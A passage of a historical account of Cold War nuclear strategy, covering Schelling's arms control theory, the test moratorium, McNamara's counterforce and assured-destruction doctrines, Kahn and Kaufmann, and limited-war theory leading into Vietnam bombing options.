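"Reciprocal Measures" shows most clearly how far arms control had departed from disarmament. Schelling complained that people still discussed armaments as if they could only go up, in an arms race, or down, under arms control. He thought it an open question whether the United States should negotiate for "more arms, less arms, different kinds of arms" or for new arrangements governing the weapons it already had. His own missile calculations had suggested that a high limit could be safer than a low one.

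Arms control might therefore cost more than an arms race, because a government that wanted a force able to wait out a crisis would have to buy expensive shelters, mobile missiles and reliable communications. He noted that officials still talked as though disarmament could only save money.

He also denied that agreement required trust. Both sides wanted to avoid a war started by a false alarm, however much they hated each other, and pretending to trust an enemy only made that common interest harder to see. Ancient rulers had exchanged hostages, drunk from the same glass, and even exchanged spies so that each side would receive information it could believe.

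Hostile governments might still find it worthwhile to exchange information. Suppose each side feels safe as long as the other has no more than twice as many missiles. If both know the numbers, they can stop at a modest level, but a side that has to guess may overestimate the other's force, build too many missiles, and frighten the other into building more. Schelling thought the Soviet Union might want the Americans to know the truth about the "missile gap", provided it could prove it without revealing where its missiles were. Foster had reported from Geneva how much the Soviet military valued keeping those locations secret.

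Schelling acknowledged that whether a given limit was good or bad depended on technical analysis that most people, including most officials, would never follow. The analysis also went out of date. A satellite that gave warning one year might be finding targets for an attacker the next, and a guidance system that the two sides had banned for its accuracy might turn out to be necessary for safer mobile missiles. He also recognised that if negotiators divided the problem into pieces small enough to analyse, each piece would tend to favour one side too much for the other to accept.

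### The unwritten moratorium

Schelling's best example of arms control was the moratorium on nuclear tests, which had no treaty and no inspectors. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a test ban in Geneva on 31 October 1958, and by the time he wrote, all three had gone well over a year without a known test. He admitted that someone might have cheated with tests that were easy to disguise. He thought the moratorium held because each side would probably resume testing if the other did, and that a written treaty would depend on the same threat.

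Meanwhile, the formal negotiations were in trouble over inspection. In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides had designed a network of detection stations. Americans expected it to identify underground explosions of 5 kilotons or more with 80 to 90 per cent confidence. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III*, American tests that autumn showed that it could do this only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. Identifying smaller tests would require far more visits to suspicious sites. John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, understood that a 5-kiloton limit might require 100 inspections and a 1-kiloton limit might require 1,800.

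Schelling thought unwritten limits had to be simple because the two sides could not discuss the details. Both could recognise a rule of "no tests" and notice when the other broke it. If each government chose for itself which sizes, altitudes and places of testing to give up, they would probably choose differently and then quarrel about whether the sacrifices were equal. He believed the two sides already had similar understandings that patrolling bombers would stay behind certain lines and that neither side would jam the other's military communications.

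A silent agreement works only if the enemy understands it, though. If the United States spent heavily on a more secure missile force, Soviet observers might see only a larger American military budget. Dulles had similarly worried that the Soviets would misread bombers flying north under fail-safe. Schelling wanted the government to explain its reasoning openly at home so that the Soviet Union might overhear it, but he doubted that the Pentagon, the State Department and Congress could keep to one message.

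Schelling recognised a practice that governments already followed and explained why it might work. At the 1958 meeting about Geneva, for example, Quarles had suggested that the United States give up very small tests, which no inspection system could detect, through a unilateral statement instead of a treaty. The United States could withdraw the promise if the Soviet Union turned out to be testing.

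The moratorium lasted until 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union began a large series of tests. The United States resumed testing two weeks later. The sanction worked as Schelling had described, but it had not prevented the breach. A large test series takes months to prepare, so the Soviet Union had almost certainly been getting ready while it was still abstaining, and the unwritten understanding did not require it to give notice. A 1963 treaty banned tests everywhere except underground. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) counts it as the Cold War rivals' first major signed arms control agreement.

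### The case for disarmament

Many people found this perverse. If nuclear weapons were the danger, making them safer to keep seemed to guarantee that governments would keep them. Wiesner, who favoured comprehensive limits, wrote in Daedalus that wars had recurred with distressing regularity and had recently become larger each time. He saw every reason to expect another if governments carried on as they were. Disarmers also argued that large arsenals gave soldiers more political influence, and that preparing for an enemy's treachery made the enemy less trustworthy.

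Anatol Rapoport, who had made Richardson's theory of arms races better known, argued in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) that nuclear strategists were caught in the self-defeating logic of the prisoner's dilemma and had left conscience out of their reasoning. Schelling had also looked for ways for the two sides to cooperate, but only where cooperation served each side's self-interest.

Wilson, the historian of Schelling's stability model, adds that the new vocabulary changed what counted as a serious proposal. Earlier sceptics had dismissed abolition as utopian, saying that the world could not get rid of nuclear weapons. Once stability was the goal, strategists could also dismiss it as destabilising, arguing that the world might be less safe without them.

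The arms controllers began their reply with verification. Inspectors can count missiles at known bases fairly well, but finding the last few hidden bombs in a large country is harder, and the test ban talks had shown how quickly the number of inspections could grow. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped to start the American bomb project, hoped to get round this by having governments encourage their own scientists and engineers to report violations. The idea had some merit, since a secret weapons programme needs many such people, but it could work only if Soviet engineers could safely inform on their own government.

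Schelling put more weight on rearmament. A disarmed country would still know how to build bombs. If two such countries quarrelled, the first to rearm could gain an enormous advantage, so their race to rearm might be more violent than an arms race between heavily armed countries. He suggested that Americans had reacted so calmly to Sputnik because they had enough weapons that no single Soviet achievement could upset the balance.

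Schelling's argument is a strong objection to a disarmament treaty that leaves everything else in world politics unchanged. It is less persuasive as a comparison of dangers, because it concerns the chance of war, and many advocates of disarmament cared at least as much about the scale of war. Countries that had to rebuild their arsenals would need months or years, during which they might settle their dispute, and they would begin any war with few bombs. If deterrence failed between two countries with large arsenals, far more people could die in an afternoon.

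Schelling also accused his opponents of a double standard, saying they thought mankind too foolish to keep weapons without using them, yet wise enough to give them all up and never rearm. A similar charge can be made against strategists who thought governments too suspicious to disarm, because they relied on those governments to stay calm through every crisis for as long as the weapons existed. Schelling conceded that stable deterrence was "a poor second best" to a peaceful world without arms, but he thought it the better choice when the likely alternative was war.

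### RAND, the universities and the new agency

RAND's main contribution to arms control was the idea that forces should be able to survive an attack. Schelling also wrote his first paper connecting this idea with disarmament during his year there. But diplomats were already discussing surprise attack by then, and he credited much of the change in thinking to the attention that subject had received. One of the twenty Daedalus authors, Kahn, came from RAND, as did several of the critics at the May meeting.

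People from Harvard and MIT did most of the organising, with money from a private foundation. Within the government, the president's science advisers had the best access. Kistiakowsky reached the central conclusion of 1958, that inspection needed to be combined with limits on forces, in a group drawn from government agencies and the scientific community. Unlike Wohlstetter, he could take it directly to Eisenhower.

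The same people's experience helped create the American arms control agency. Under Eisenhower, officials had assembled a new team for each negotiation, and the science advisers had complained about the results. Senator Hubert Humphrey, who chaired a subcommittee on disarmament, wrote for Daedalus about how the government should organise the work. In 1961 Kennedy asked John McCloy to draft a law establishing the agency. McCloy, a lawyer and banker, had been present when Foster reported to Dulles on Geneva. Congress passed the law, Kennedy signed it on 26 September, and Foster became the agency's first director.

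The new body was called the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, a name that satisfied both camps. The law defined the two terms together as the limitation, control, reduction or elimination of armed forces and armaments "under international agreement". This definition excluded the kind of arms control Schelling preferred, which required no signed agreement.

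## Counterforce targeting in McNamara's Pentagon, 1961–1964

The Kennedy administration also hired several RAND analysts to help run the Defense Department. Robert McNamara, the new secretary of defence, had been president of the Ford Motor Company and knew little about nuclear strategy. He made Charles Hitch, the head of RAND's economics division, his comptroller, and Hitch brought in Alain Enthoven and Henry Rowen. McNamara recalled in the later WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that the three "quickly brought me up to speed". William Kaufmann left RAND for MIT the same year and advised McNamara part-time.

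These men had to persuade the Air Force when they worked at RAND, but at the Pentagon they drafted the secretary's decisions. *Thinking About America's Defense* (Kent 2008) describes the annual memorandum in which McNamara set out his strategy and the forces to carry it out. Enthoven wrote the part on nuclear forces, which was usually about thirty pages. The Joint Chiefs could comment on it but had no veto. Glenn Kent, an Air Force officer, admired those pages despite several heated arguments with Enthoven.

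### SIOP-62

The war plan McNamara inherited was a few weeks old. The Air Force had wanted SAC to take control of the Navy's Polaris submarines, and the Navy had fiercely resisted. Kent, then a colonel, suggested asking for a single plan without a single command. A joint staff in Omaha, under SAC's commander, would write the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP.

The services then argued about how many bombers would get through and how much damage was enough. Kent got around this by defining the plan as the best use of the available weapons, so it only had to specify which weapon went to which aim point. Whether the resulting destruction was too little or too much became a separate question. Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates accepted this, and the chiefs approved the plan in December 1960. It was clever staff work, but it gave the planners no reason to stop before they had assigned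 every weapon they had.

In June 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Joint Chiefs estimated how many people U.S. war plans would kill. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) describes their declassified report. The full force would attack 295 Soviet cities and kill about 108 million people in the Soviet Union, roughly half the population. (The chiefs called this 54 per cent of 217 million, which would be 117 million.) Another 104 million would die in China and 2.6 million in Poland, where the Soviet Union had air defences. The alert force alone would kill about 80 million Soviet citizens.

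The planners wanted a 95 per cent assurance of destroying any target that directly threatened the United States, so they often aimed several weapons at one place. By April 1961 they had assigned 1,706 alert weapons to 725 aim points. Even so, the chiefs expected a pre-emptive American attack to severely damage only 42 per cent of the Soviet Union's strategic attack forces, which meant that the plan could not protect the United States from retaliation, even though it could destroy Soviet society.

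The war plan also gave the president almost no choice. Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist on the White House staff, criticised its single set of targets in a study that circulated with the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum for General Parker* (1961). China would suffer in a war over Berlin even if it had not joined in. General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, had objected to China's inclusion when the chiefs reviewed the plan.

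### Kahn on fighting a nuclear war

Herman Kahn gave the fullest public argument for planning what to do if deterrence failed. His 1960 book, *On Thermonuclear War*, grew out of lectures and ran to more than 650 pages. Kahn argued that a nuclear war could have very different results depending on how each side fought and prepared, whereas many people thought any such war would end civilisation and so there was nothing to plan. One table paired 2 million American deaths with an economic recovery time of one year, 20 million with ten years, and 160 million with a century. He asked whether the survivors would envy the dead, and thought that with preparation most would not.

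He also argued that reducing likely American deaths could make the American promise to defend Western Europe easier to believe. Keeping that promise might mean using nuclear weapons first, and Soviet leaders would doubt that a president would do so if he expected to lose most of the American population. Kahn had asked Americans how many deaths they would accept to keep the promise. After a quarter of an hour's discussion, he reported, they usually named a figure between 10 and 60 million. Fallout shelters, air defences and attacks on Soviet bombers could bring the likely loss down towards such figures.

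Kahn answered people who wanted deterrence to be as terrible as possible with the Doomsday Machine, an imaginary computer wired to enough bombs to kill everyone on earth if the Soviet Union crossed a stated line. It would be frightening, automatic and fairly cheap, so by most usual standards it would deter better than the Strategic Air Command. Nobody wanted one, because a single failure would kill everyone. Kahn concluded that people did care what happened after deterrence failed, even if they said otherwise.

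The mathematician James Newman, reviewing Kahn's book in *Scientific American*, called it "a moral tract on mass murder". A more damaging objection is that the recovery times were guesses. Kahn supposed that small towns and undamaged industry could rebuild the large cities, but no economy had ever lost most of its cities in a day. Preparations to survive a war may also look to the enemy like preparations to start one, the danger Schelling described in his theory of stability. Wohlstetter and Rowen had been more cautious in 1959, asking in RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* whether attacks on enemy forces and defences for the population were "necessary or, for that matter, feasible".

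### Kaufmann's proposal

Kaufmann turned this general case into a strategy. If the Soviet Union attacked, the United States would first strike bomber bases, missile sites and other military targets, avoiding cities as far as possible. It would keep a second, well-protected force in reserve, aimed at Soviet cities, and tell the Soviet government about it. It would then try to negotiate an end to the war.

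The reserve was essential to the idea because the Soviet government would have reason to hold back only while it had surviving cities that the United States could still destroy. Schelling had described populations as hostages for their governments' good behaviour in peacetime, and Kaufmann proposed sparing them so that they would remain hostages after war had begun.

Kaufmann developed the proposal at RAND and briefed it to Air Force audiences in 1960. The Air Force had its own reason to listen, because Navy officers were arguing that a modest number of Polaris submarines aimed at cities would be enough to deter the Soviet Union, which would have left little work for SAC's bombers. Polaris missiles were too inaccurate to attack protected bases, and General White, the Air Force chief of staff, saw that a strategy aimed at military targets required the kind of force he already had. White encouraged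 Kaufmann, but Power, at SAC, did not. In his history of the strategists, the journalist Fred Kaplan describes Power interrupting a briefing to ask why anyone should want restraint when the whole point was to kill the enemy.

McNamara heard the case against counterforce before he heard the case for it. On 26 January 1961, members of the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, a Pentagon study team, briefed him on a report they had finished in December. According to an *Editorial Note* by the State Department's Office of the Historian, they had found that attacks on Soviet forces could not reliably prevent unacceptable damage to the United States, even if the United States struck first. They also found that each side could keep a retaliatory force that the other could not neutralise. They recommended a force that could clearly do great damage, and separate means of meeting local attacks locally.

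Kaufmann gave his briefing two weeks later, on 10 February, and McNamara took his side. In March McNamara ordered a review, which Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) traces through to the next war plan. Daniel Ellsberg, another RAND analyst, helped draft the new guidance. In *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara, June 15*, Lemnitzer replied for the Joint Chiefs that they agreed with the aims, including greater control over the response and less incidental destruction. The White House, however, complained that a policy draft from the Pentagon office where Rowen worked had not dealt adequately with the problems of counterforce, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*.

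SIOP-63 took effect in August 1962. It had five main options, from an attack on Soviet nuclear forces alone to an attack on everything, and the president could leave out China or the countries of Eastern Europe. No earlier RAND idea had shaped a war plan so directly, and the order came only a month after Kaufmann briefed McNamara. But the analysts needed a secretary who was already looking for an alternative, and McNamara had seen the single plan in Omaha a few days before the briefing.

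### Athens and Ann Arbor

McNamara explained the strategy to the NATO allies at a secret meeting in Athens in May 1962. He told them that in a war in 1966, perhaps 75 million Americans and 115 million Europeans would die if the Soviet Union attacked cities as well as military targets. If both sides kept to military targets, the figures might fall to 25 million Americans and somewhat fewer Europeans.

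In June he gave a public version at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor, in a speech Kaufmann had helped to write. McNamara (1962), in *The No-Cities Doctrine*, told the graduating students that the main aim in a nuclear war should be the destruction of the enemy's forces, "not of his civilian population". He said the United States would keep enough in reserve to destroy Soviet society "if driven to it", which gave an opponent "the strongest imaginable incentive" to spare American cities.

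Much of the speech was about Britain and France. Controlled bargaining would be impossible if an ally with a small force of its own fired at Moscow while Washington was trying to spare the city. McNamara called such forces "dangerous, expensive, prone to obsolescence, and lacking in credibility as a deterrent".

The allies took offence. France was building its own force for use against Soviet cities because it could not afford one that could attack anything else. The British already had their own force, and McNamara clarified later that month that he had not meant them. Some Europeans also suspected that the president planned to spare Soviet cities as a way to keep a war off American soil.

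Khrushchev accused McNamara of trying to make nuclear war acceptable. Soviet objections were partly practical, because McNamara's proposal to spare cities was much more attractive to the stronger side. Many Soviet bases were near cities, and with far fewer missiles than the United States, the Soviet Union could not use them against American silos and bombers and expect to have enough left to bargain with.

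The strategy also worked much better as a first strike, because it was meant to destroy bombers still on the ground and missiles still in their silos. McNamara always presented it as a reply to a Soviet attack, but Kaysen's study of September 1961 had included a small surprise raid on 88 aim points, for use if the Berlin crisis led to war. Kaysen thought the raid might disarm the Soviet Union's long-range forces and kill fewer than a million people. Nobody ordered it, and its success would have depended on finding every missile.

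In November 1962, the Joint Chiefs told McNamara that a first-strike capability was "both feasible and desirable", according to another *Editorial Note* by the Office of the Historian. They agreed that the United States could not escape serious damage, but they wanted to be able to attack first and emerge relatively stronger. They also wanted to be able to use Kaufmann's bargaining, which they called a "coercive strategy", after an American first strike.

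### How many missiles

Counterforce set no obvious limit on the size of the American force. Each new Soviet missile was another target, and a protected one might need several American missiles. McNamara, in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, had already confronted this in the autumn of 1961. For the 1963 budget the Air Force wanted 600 more Minuteman missiles in fixed silos and the Joint Chiefs wanted 300. He recommended 100. The longer plans differed even more:

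| Missiles planned for mid-1967 | McNamara | Air Force and Navy |
|---|---|---|
| Minuteman in fixed silos | 900 | 2,300 |
| Mobile Minuteman | 100 | 300 |
| Polaris | 656 | 720 |
| All ICBMs and Polaris | 1,887 | 3,569 |

The services' forces would have cost about $10 billion more over five years. McNamara told Kennedy that the money would buy very little extra destruction. His staff had estimated what each force could do after a well-executed Soviet first strike, in a middling case and in one where everything went badly. Some of their results for 1967 follow, as percentages of the targets destroyed:

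| Target | McNamara, middling | Services, middling | McNamara, bad | Services, bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry in large cities | 79 | 79 | 68 | 68 |
| Bomber bases | 94 | 99 | 81 | 99 |
| Unprotected ICBM sites | 82 | 97 | 43 | 97 |
| Protected ICBM sites | 7 | 25 | 1 | 5 |

McNamara's claim holds for cities, where the extra missiles added nothing. It is much weaker for bomber bases and unprotected missiles if the war went badly. The bottom row was a bigger problem for his own strategy, because neither force could destroy many Soviet missiles once the Soviet Union put them in protected silos, a step he thought reasonably likely. He had these figures several months before he spoke at Ann Arbor.

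McNamara was under pressure from both sides. Taylor reported in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* that the services thought the programme for general war too small, while a number of Kennedy's staff thought it too big.

McNamara needed a standard for sizing the nuclear force that would not grow with the Soviet arsenal, and he based it on cities. By late 1963 his test was assured destruction, the ability to inflict a stated level of damage on Soviet society after absorbing a first strike. *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* gives the levels as 150 cities, 30 per cent of the population, or 68 million people, and half of the country's industry. Because of this test, Kermit Gordon, the budget director, questioned buying any Minuteman missiles beyond the 950 already approved. The total eventually settled at 1,000.

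The levels of destruction came largely from the point at which additional warheads did little more damage. McNamara's figures to Congress in 1968 showed that 400 one-megaton warheads reaching their targets would kill about 30 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy 76 per cent of Soviet industry. Another 400 would raise these to 39 and 77 per cent. The calculation does not show that Soviet leaders would risk losing 20 per cent of their people but not 30.

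The number of Minuteman missiles did not come from the new test. McNamara had recommended 1,000 fixed and mobile Minutemen in 1961, when he was planning to attack Soviet forces, and he ended with the same total under a policy based on destroying cities. In an October 1963 paper, since published by the Office of the Historian, Kaysen predicted that Enthoven would meet his criticisms by changing "the rationale of the DOD figures without changing the figures". The doctrine was most useful to McNamara as an argument against buying more missiles.

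### Kent's study of damage limitation

Besides attacking Soviet forces, the United States could reduce its losses by building shelters, shooting down bombers, hunting submarines and trying to intercept missiles. Early in 1964 Kent, by then a brigadier general in the Pentagon's research office, began studying how well all these measures would work together and how best to divide money among them. He worked for Harold Brown, the director of research, and joined RAND only after retiring from the Air Force.

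His team drew circles on a map of the United States, each covering about the area that a one-megaton bomb would destroy, and ranked them by population and industry. They assumed that the Soviet Union would aim at the most valuable circles first and adjust its attack to whatever defences it met. They then moved money between the programmes until an extra dollar would save the same number of lives in each.

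The United States would have to spend $28 billion to keep 70 per cent of Americans alive against one assumed Soviet force. The best division of that money was $12.8 billion for missile defence, about $6 billion for offensive missiles, $5.2 billion for civil defence, about $3 billion for defence against bombers and about $1 billion for hunting submarines.

The Soviet Union could reply by building more missiles, so Kent compared what each side would have to spend. In his published report, the ratio of American to Soviet spending was 0.8 for 70 per cent survival, meaning that the defender paid less than the attacker, and 1.7 for 90 per cent. Kent later decided that the official exchange rate had made Soviet missiles look too expensive. When he assumed that they cost about as much as American ones, the ratios became roughly 2 to 1 and 6 to 1, and he used these figures to brief McNamara. The case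 against trying to save 90 per cent was strong with either set of figures, but the case against trying to save 70 per cent depended on the revised ones.

McNamara concluded that the United States would probably lose this race and should avoid it. He added that critics would point to more than 60 million dead even if the programme worked. According to Kent, McNamara then suggested negotiating limits on nationwide missile defences, which might lead to limits on offensive weapons.

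The documents suggest that Kent's study had less effect than he believed. He thought it had led the administration to more or less abandon damage limitation, and that the aim had disappeared from the 1964 memorandum. But assured destruction was already the main test in November 1963, before he had started the study. McNamara (1964) also kept damage limitation as an aim in *Intolerable Punishment to Any Industrialized Nation*, his December memorandum to President Johnson. The copy at the National Security Archive puts assured destruction first but still discusses how a mixture of forces and defences might limit damage. Kent's arithmetic gave McNamara a much better reason for a decision he had largely made, and it made large spending on damage limitation hard to defend.

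The same study increased the planned attack on Soviet missiles. Enthoven had allowed no warheads for Soviet silos, reasoning that most would be empty in a second strike. Kent calculated that one warhead for each was worthwhile even if only a fifth still held missiles, and Enthoven agreed. An Air Force general wanted two, claiming that each warhead had a 90 per cent chance of destroying a silo. Kent pointed out that this weakened the general's case, since a second warhead would then add only 9 percentage points. The general complained to LeMay, now Air Force chief of staff. LeMay opened a meeting by announcing that he intended to demote Kent, but left without doing so.

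### From assured destruction to limited options

Assured destruction governed McNamara's public statements and how many missiles he would buy, but SAC's planners continued to aim most of their weapons at military targets. McNamara's 1961 planning list included 200 urban and industrial aim points for 1967, out of a total of 1,350 to 2,200. Choosing a force by its ability to destroy cities did not commit anyone to firing it at them. SIOP-63's options survived, with changes, for more than a decade.

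McNamara's analysts had less success with SAC's war plan than with the budget. Kent recounts that in the mid- to late 1960s three of them visited SAC, criticised about ten of the plan's assumptions and proposed an outside review. Air Force leaders feared that the analysts meant to take the planning away from SAC. Kent was told to discredit their report, and he attacked its weakest point, the claim that it was "ridiculous" to aim 200 warheads at a suspected missile defence system near Tallinn, in Estonia. He showed that four or five warheads for each of the 40 sites was about right if each interceptor had an 80 per cent chance of stopping a warhead, the worst case in the intelligence estimates. SAC's planners had assumed about 65 per cent, which by the same calculation required three per site. The analysts declined to argue about numbers, and the review never took place.

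The limit on missiles did not limit warheads for long. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara kept the planned total at 1,000 Minutemen for the 1968 budget but proposed giving 400 of them several warheads each. If those 400 carried three each, the full force could attack 1,800 targets.

Limited counterforce attacks returned to declared policy under James Schlesinger, who had worked at RAND in the 1960s and became secretary of defence in 1973. President Nixon had asked in 1970 whether a president facing a nuclear attack should be left with only the option of ordering the mass killing of enemy civilians. In January 1974 Nixon signed a directive calling for smaller options, some against only a few targets, that would spare other targets so that the enemy still had something to lose. Schlesinger announced the change that month. His reasoning was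 close to Kaufmann's, but he wanted attacks far smaller than the smallest in SIOP-63.

The return of counterforce targeting also revived the old problem of sparing cities. Schlesinger told senators that a Soviet attack on American missile fields alone might kill about 800,000 people. After outside scientists questioned the assumptions about fallout and shelter, the Pentagon raised its estimates to between several million and about 20 million deaths.

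## Limited war theory, flexible response and Vietnam

Kaufmann's plan for sparing cities dealt with a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Throughout the 1950s, another war like Korea was more likely, over a country that mattered much less to Americans than their own cities did. In a limited war, the sides restrict their aims, weapons, targets or territory. Civilian strategists wrote a good deal about such wars between 1954 and 1960, and their ideas had some influence on how the United States rearmed under Kennedy and how it bombed North Vietnam.

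### The case against massive retaliation

Kaufmann published "The Requirements of Deterrence" in November 1954, two years before he joined RAND. He accepted deterrence but objected that massive retaliation depended on an enemy believing something unlikely. The enemy had to believe that the United States was both able and willing to carry out its threat, and he would judge its willingness by what Americans had done before and what their public would tolerate. The record was discouraging, since the United States had not used atomic bombs in Korea. In May 1954, four months after Dulles announced massive retaliation, it also let the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Indochina fall without intervening.

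The threat was also out of proportion to the stakes. If communist forces invaded a small ally, a president who had threatened all-out war would have to start one, and perhaps lose several American cities, or admit he had been bluffing. Both the invaders and the ally could work this out beforehand. A promise to send two divisions would frighten the invaders less but be much easier to believe. Kaufmann wanted responses proportionate to the attack, which meant paying for troops who could fight local wars.

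Kissinger was among others arriving at the same view. In *Force and Diplomacy in the Nuclear Age*, he wrote in 1956 that massive retaliation posed risks "out of proportion to the objectives to be achieved". He criticized the slogan "there is no alternative to peace" just as strongly, arguing that it relieved the Soviet Union of much of the risk of aggression. In a book the following year, he argued that the United States could fight a limited war with small nuclear weapons if both sides observed rules about the weapons' size and use.

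Robert Osgood, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, published *Limited War* in 1957 too. He was mainly concerned with keeping war subordinate to policy. Rosen (1982) points out in *Vietnam and the American Theory of Limited War* that Osgood treated war as the upper end of a scale of international conflict and wanted the president to control it closely. Osgood expected Americans to dislike fighting this way but thought they should do it anyway. He also thought a war of attrition would favour the side with the stronger economy.

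The Army had practical reasons to agree with the professors. Eisenhower's budgets had cut it from about 1.5 million soldiers in 1953 to fewer than 900,000 in 1960. General Maxwell Taylor, its chief of staff, retired in 1959 and wrote *The Uncertain Trumpet*, which called for a strategy of "flexible response" and a larger Army to carry it out.

RAND took up limited war late, and its sponsor, the Air Force, had the least to gain from the findings. *Do We Need Unlimited Forces for Limited War?*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine, argued that forces built for general war could also protect a threatened ally by destroying first the enemy's long-range weapons and then the troops threatening the ally. Schelling made RAND's most original contribution, though it was only partly RAND's. *Some Like it Cold* (Sent, 2006) reports that he joined a RAND discussion group in 1956 and spent the summer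 of 1957 in Santa Monica. His first essay on limited war had appeared in March 1957, while he was at Yale, and he wrote a second, on nuclear weapons, during his year at RAND.

### Finding limits without talking

Schelling thought two governments that both wanted to keep a war small could reach an understanding even if they were unable to negotiate, and he tried out the idea with puzzles. In one, two people commanded opposing troops on the same map. Without communicating, each had to draw the line his forces would occupy. If the lines overlapped or left a gap, the troops would fight, which neither commander wanted. Fourteen people on each side drew their line exactly along the map's river. The other 15 drew 14 different lines, and only one of the 56 ways to pair them as opponents would have avoided a battle.

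The river gave one side more than the other, but it worked because each player could expect the other to notice it and to expect the same of him. Schelling found similar results when he asked pairs of people to divide $100, knowing that neither would get anything unless their claims were compatible. Of 40 people, 36 asked for $50.

He concluded that in war, a limit the sides have not discussed must differ in kind from the alternatives, because neither can guess where on a sliding scale the other would stop. He also concluded that each side may have to accept a limit it dislikes, since breaking it could leave both without any. The ban on poison gas in the Second World War was a good example. Both sides could understand "no gas" without discussing it, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about where, how much and against whom.

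A conspicuous line also helps a side that is losing. Troops who fall back to a river can plausibly make a stand there, but if they retreat a mile beyond it, the enemy has no reason to think they will stop. In Korea, Schelling thought, the sea on three sides, the Yalu River along the Chinese border and the 38th parallel helped to contain the fighting. The United States had given the French in Indochina equipment but no troops. It could have added aircraft and still clearly stayed out of the ground war, but if it had sent a few soldiers, no one could have told how many more were coming.

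Schelling's analysis explains a good deal after the event but is harder to use in advance, because most wars offer several conspicuous lines. The North Koreans crossed the 38th parallel in June 1950, and the Americans and their allies crossed it in October. The parallel became a plausible place to stop only after both sides had failed to conquer the other half of Korea. Schelling's players also came from one country and had no reason to suspect one another. He claimed only that his analysis showed where to look for a limit, and did not estimate how often enemies would find one.

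### Nuclear weapons as a class apart

By the late 1950s the United States had nuclear weapons small enough for ground troops to use, and many officers regarded them as a better kind of artillery. Schelling accepted that the physical difference between nuclear and conventional weapons was disappearing, but argued that a difference remained because both sides thought there was one. The Yalu River had similarly served as a limit in the Korean War, although it was easy to cross and the ground on the far bank was much the same.

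Schelling suggested a test in which people try to win a prize by each writing down, separately, the same rule for the use of nuclear weapons in a limited war. The rule may restrict size, targets, rate of fire or anything else. He predicted that elaborate rules would match few others. Weapons came in every size, so the only natural stopping place was "no size, on any target".

A government that used one small nuclear weapon would therefore give up the clearest limit available, probably for later wars as well. Schelling thought that if the United States used nuclear weapons to defend Quemoy, an island held by the Chinese Nationalists, it should worry less about the island than about the precedent. The Chinese or the Russians might respond with nuclear weapons of their own, even if these did not help the invasion, to avoid accepting an inferior role.

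His argument did not rule out using nuclear weapons. He wrote that a government that wanted to use them should first weaken the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons, for instance by using nuclear explosives to move earth. A government that wanted to preserve the distinction could talk and act as if it mattered, and a test ban would help. But the argument was a problem for Kissinger's theory of limited nuclear war, which depended on enemies recognising rules they had never agreed to.

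In 1964 a reporter asked President Johnson about nuclear weapons in Vietnam, and he replied that there was "no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon". The Eisenhower administration had officially held that there was. Schelling recalled the exchange in his 2008 preface to *Arms and Influence*, where he counted five or six wars since 1945 in which a country with nuclear weapons had not used them. Schelling may have contributed to this restraint. According to Sent, Enthoven later said that he associated Schelling with stressing the difference between nuclear and other weapons. But Truman and Eisenhower had kept nuclear weapons out of Korea before Schelling wrote about them, and his own account starts from a tradition that already existed. Public revulsion and nervous allies would also have restrained Johnson without any theory of thresholds.

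### Flexible response

Kennedy adopted Taylor's phrase "flexible response" and brought Taylor back, first as an adviser and then as chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The policy was first tested in the summer of 1961, when Khrushchev renewed his demand that the Western powers leave West Berlin. American Foreign Relations' *Deterrence: Massive retaliation questioned* describes Kennedy's response as a massive build-up of conventional forces in Europe. He asked Congress for another $3.2 billion and an Army of a million soldiers.

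Former RAND analysts made the conventional build-up seem more feasible. NATO had long assumed that it faced 175 Soviet divisions, far too many to stop without nuclear weapons. Enthoven's staff argued that many of these divisions were badly under strength and that the two alliances had roughly equal numbers of soldiers. If so, NATO could hope to hold a conventional attack for some time at a price it could afford. The staff used the kind of systems analysis that RAND had applied to bomber bases, and their work probably had more influence inside the Pentagon than the literature on limited war did.

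The European allies resisted flexible response for six years. A war that looked limited from Washington could destroy West Germany, and many Europeans preferred a threat terrible enough to prevent any war. NATO adopted a version of the strategy in December 1967, after France had left the alliance's military command and could no longer block it. The strategy provided for defence at the level the attacker chose, then deliberate escalation, and finally a general nuclear response. It did not specify when NATO would move from one stage to the next, so Americans could emphasise the initial defence and Germans the escalation.

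Several things besides theory had pushed NATO toward flexible response. Soviet missiles could now reach American cities, Berlin was exposed, the Army wanted more divisions, and Kennedy was willing to pay for them. NATO had made the first use of nuclear weapons less automatic, but it still threatened to use them first and kept some 7,000 American nuclear weapons in Europe, more than when Kennedy took office.

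### Bombing as a message

In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling (1966) distinguished deterrence from "compellence", his word for threats meant to make an opponent do something, such as leave a place or stop a war. A side making a deterrent threat can wait indefinitely and act only if the opponent does what the threat forbids. Compellence usually requires the threatening side to act first and continue until the opponent complies, and it needs a deadline.

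In 1964 the United States was trying to stop North Vietnam from directing and supplying the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in South Vietnam, but the southern government was losing. That November a group of officials under William Bundy, an assistant secretary of state, set out three options. The first was to continue aid, with occasional reprisals. The second was a "full squeeze" of rapid, heavy bombing until the North gave in. The third was "progressive squeeze and talk", which meant gradually intensifying bombing while offering to negotiate. John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defence who had known Schelling since they worked together on the Marshall Plan, drafted the options. President Johnson's conduct of the war came closest to the third.

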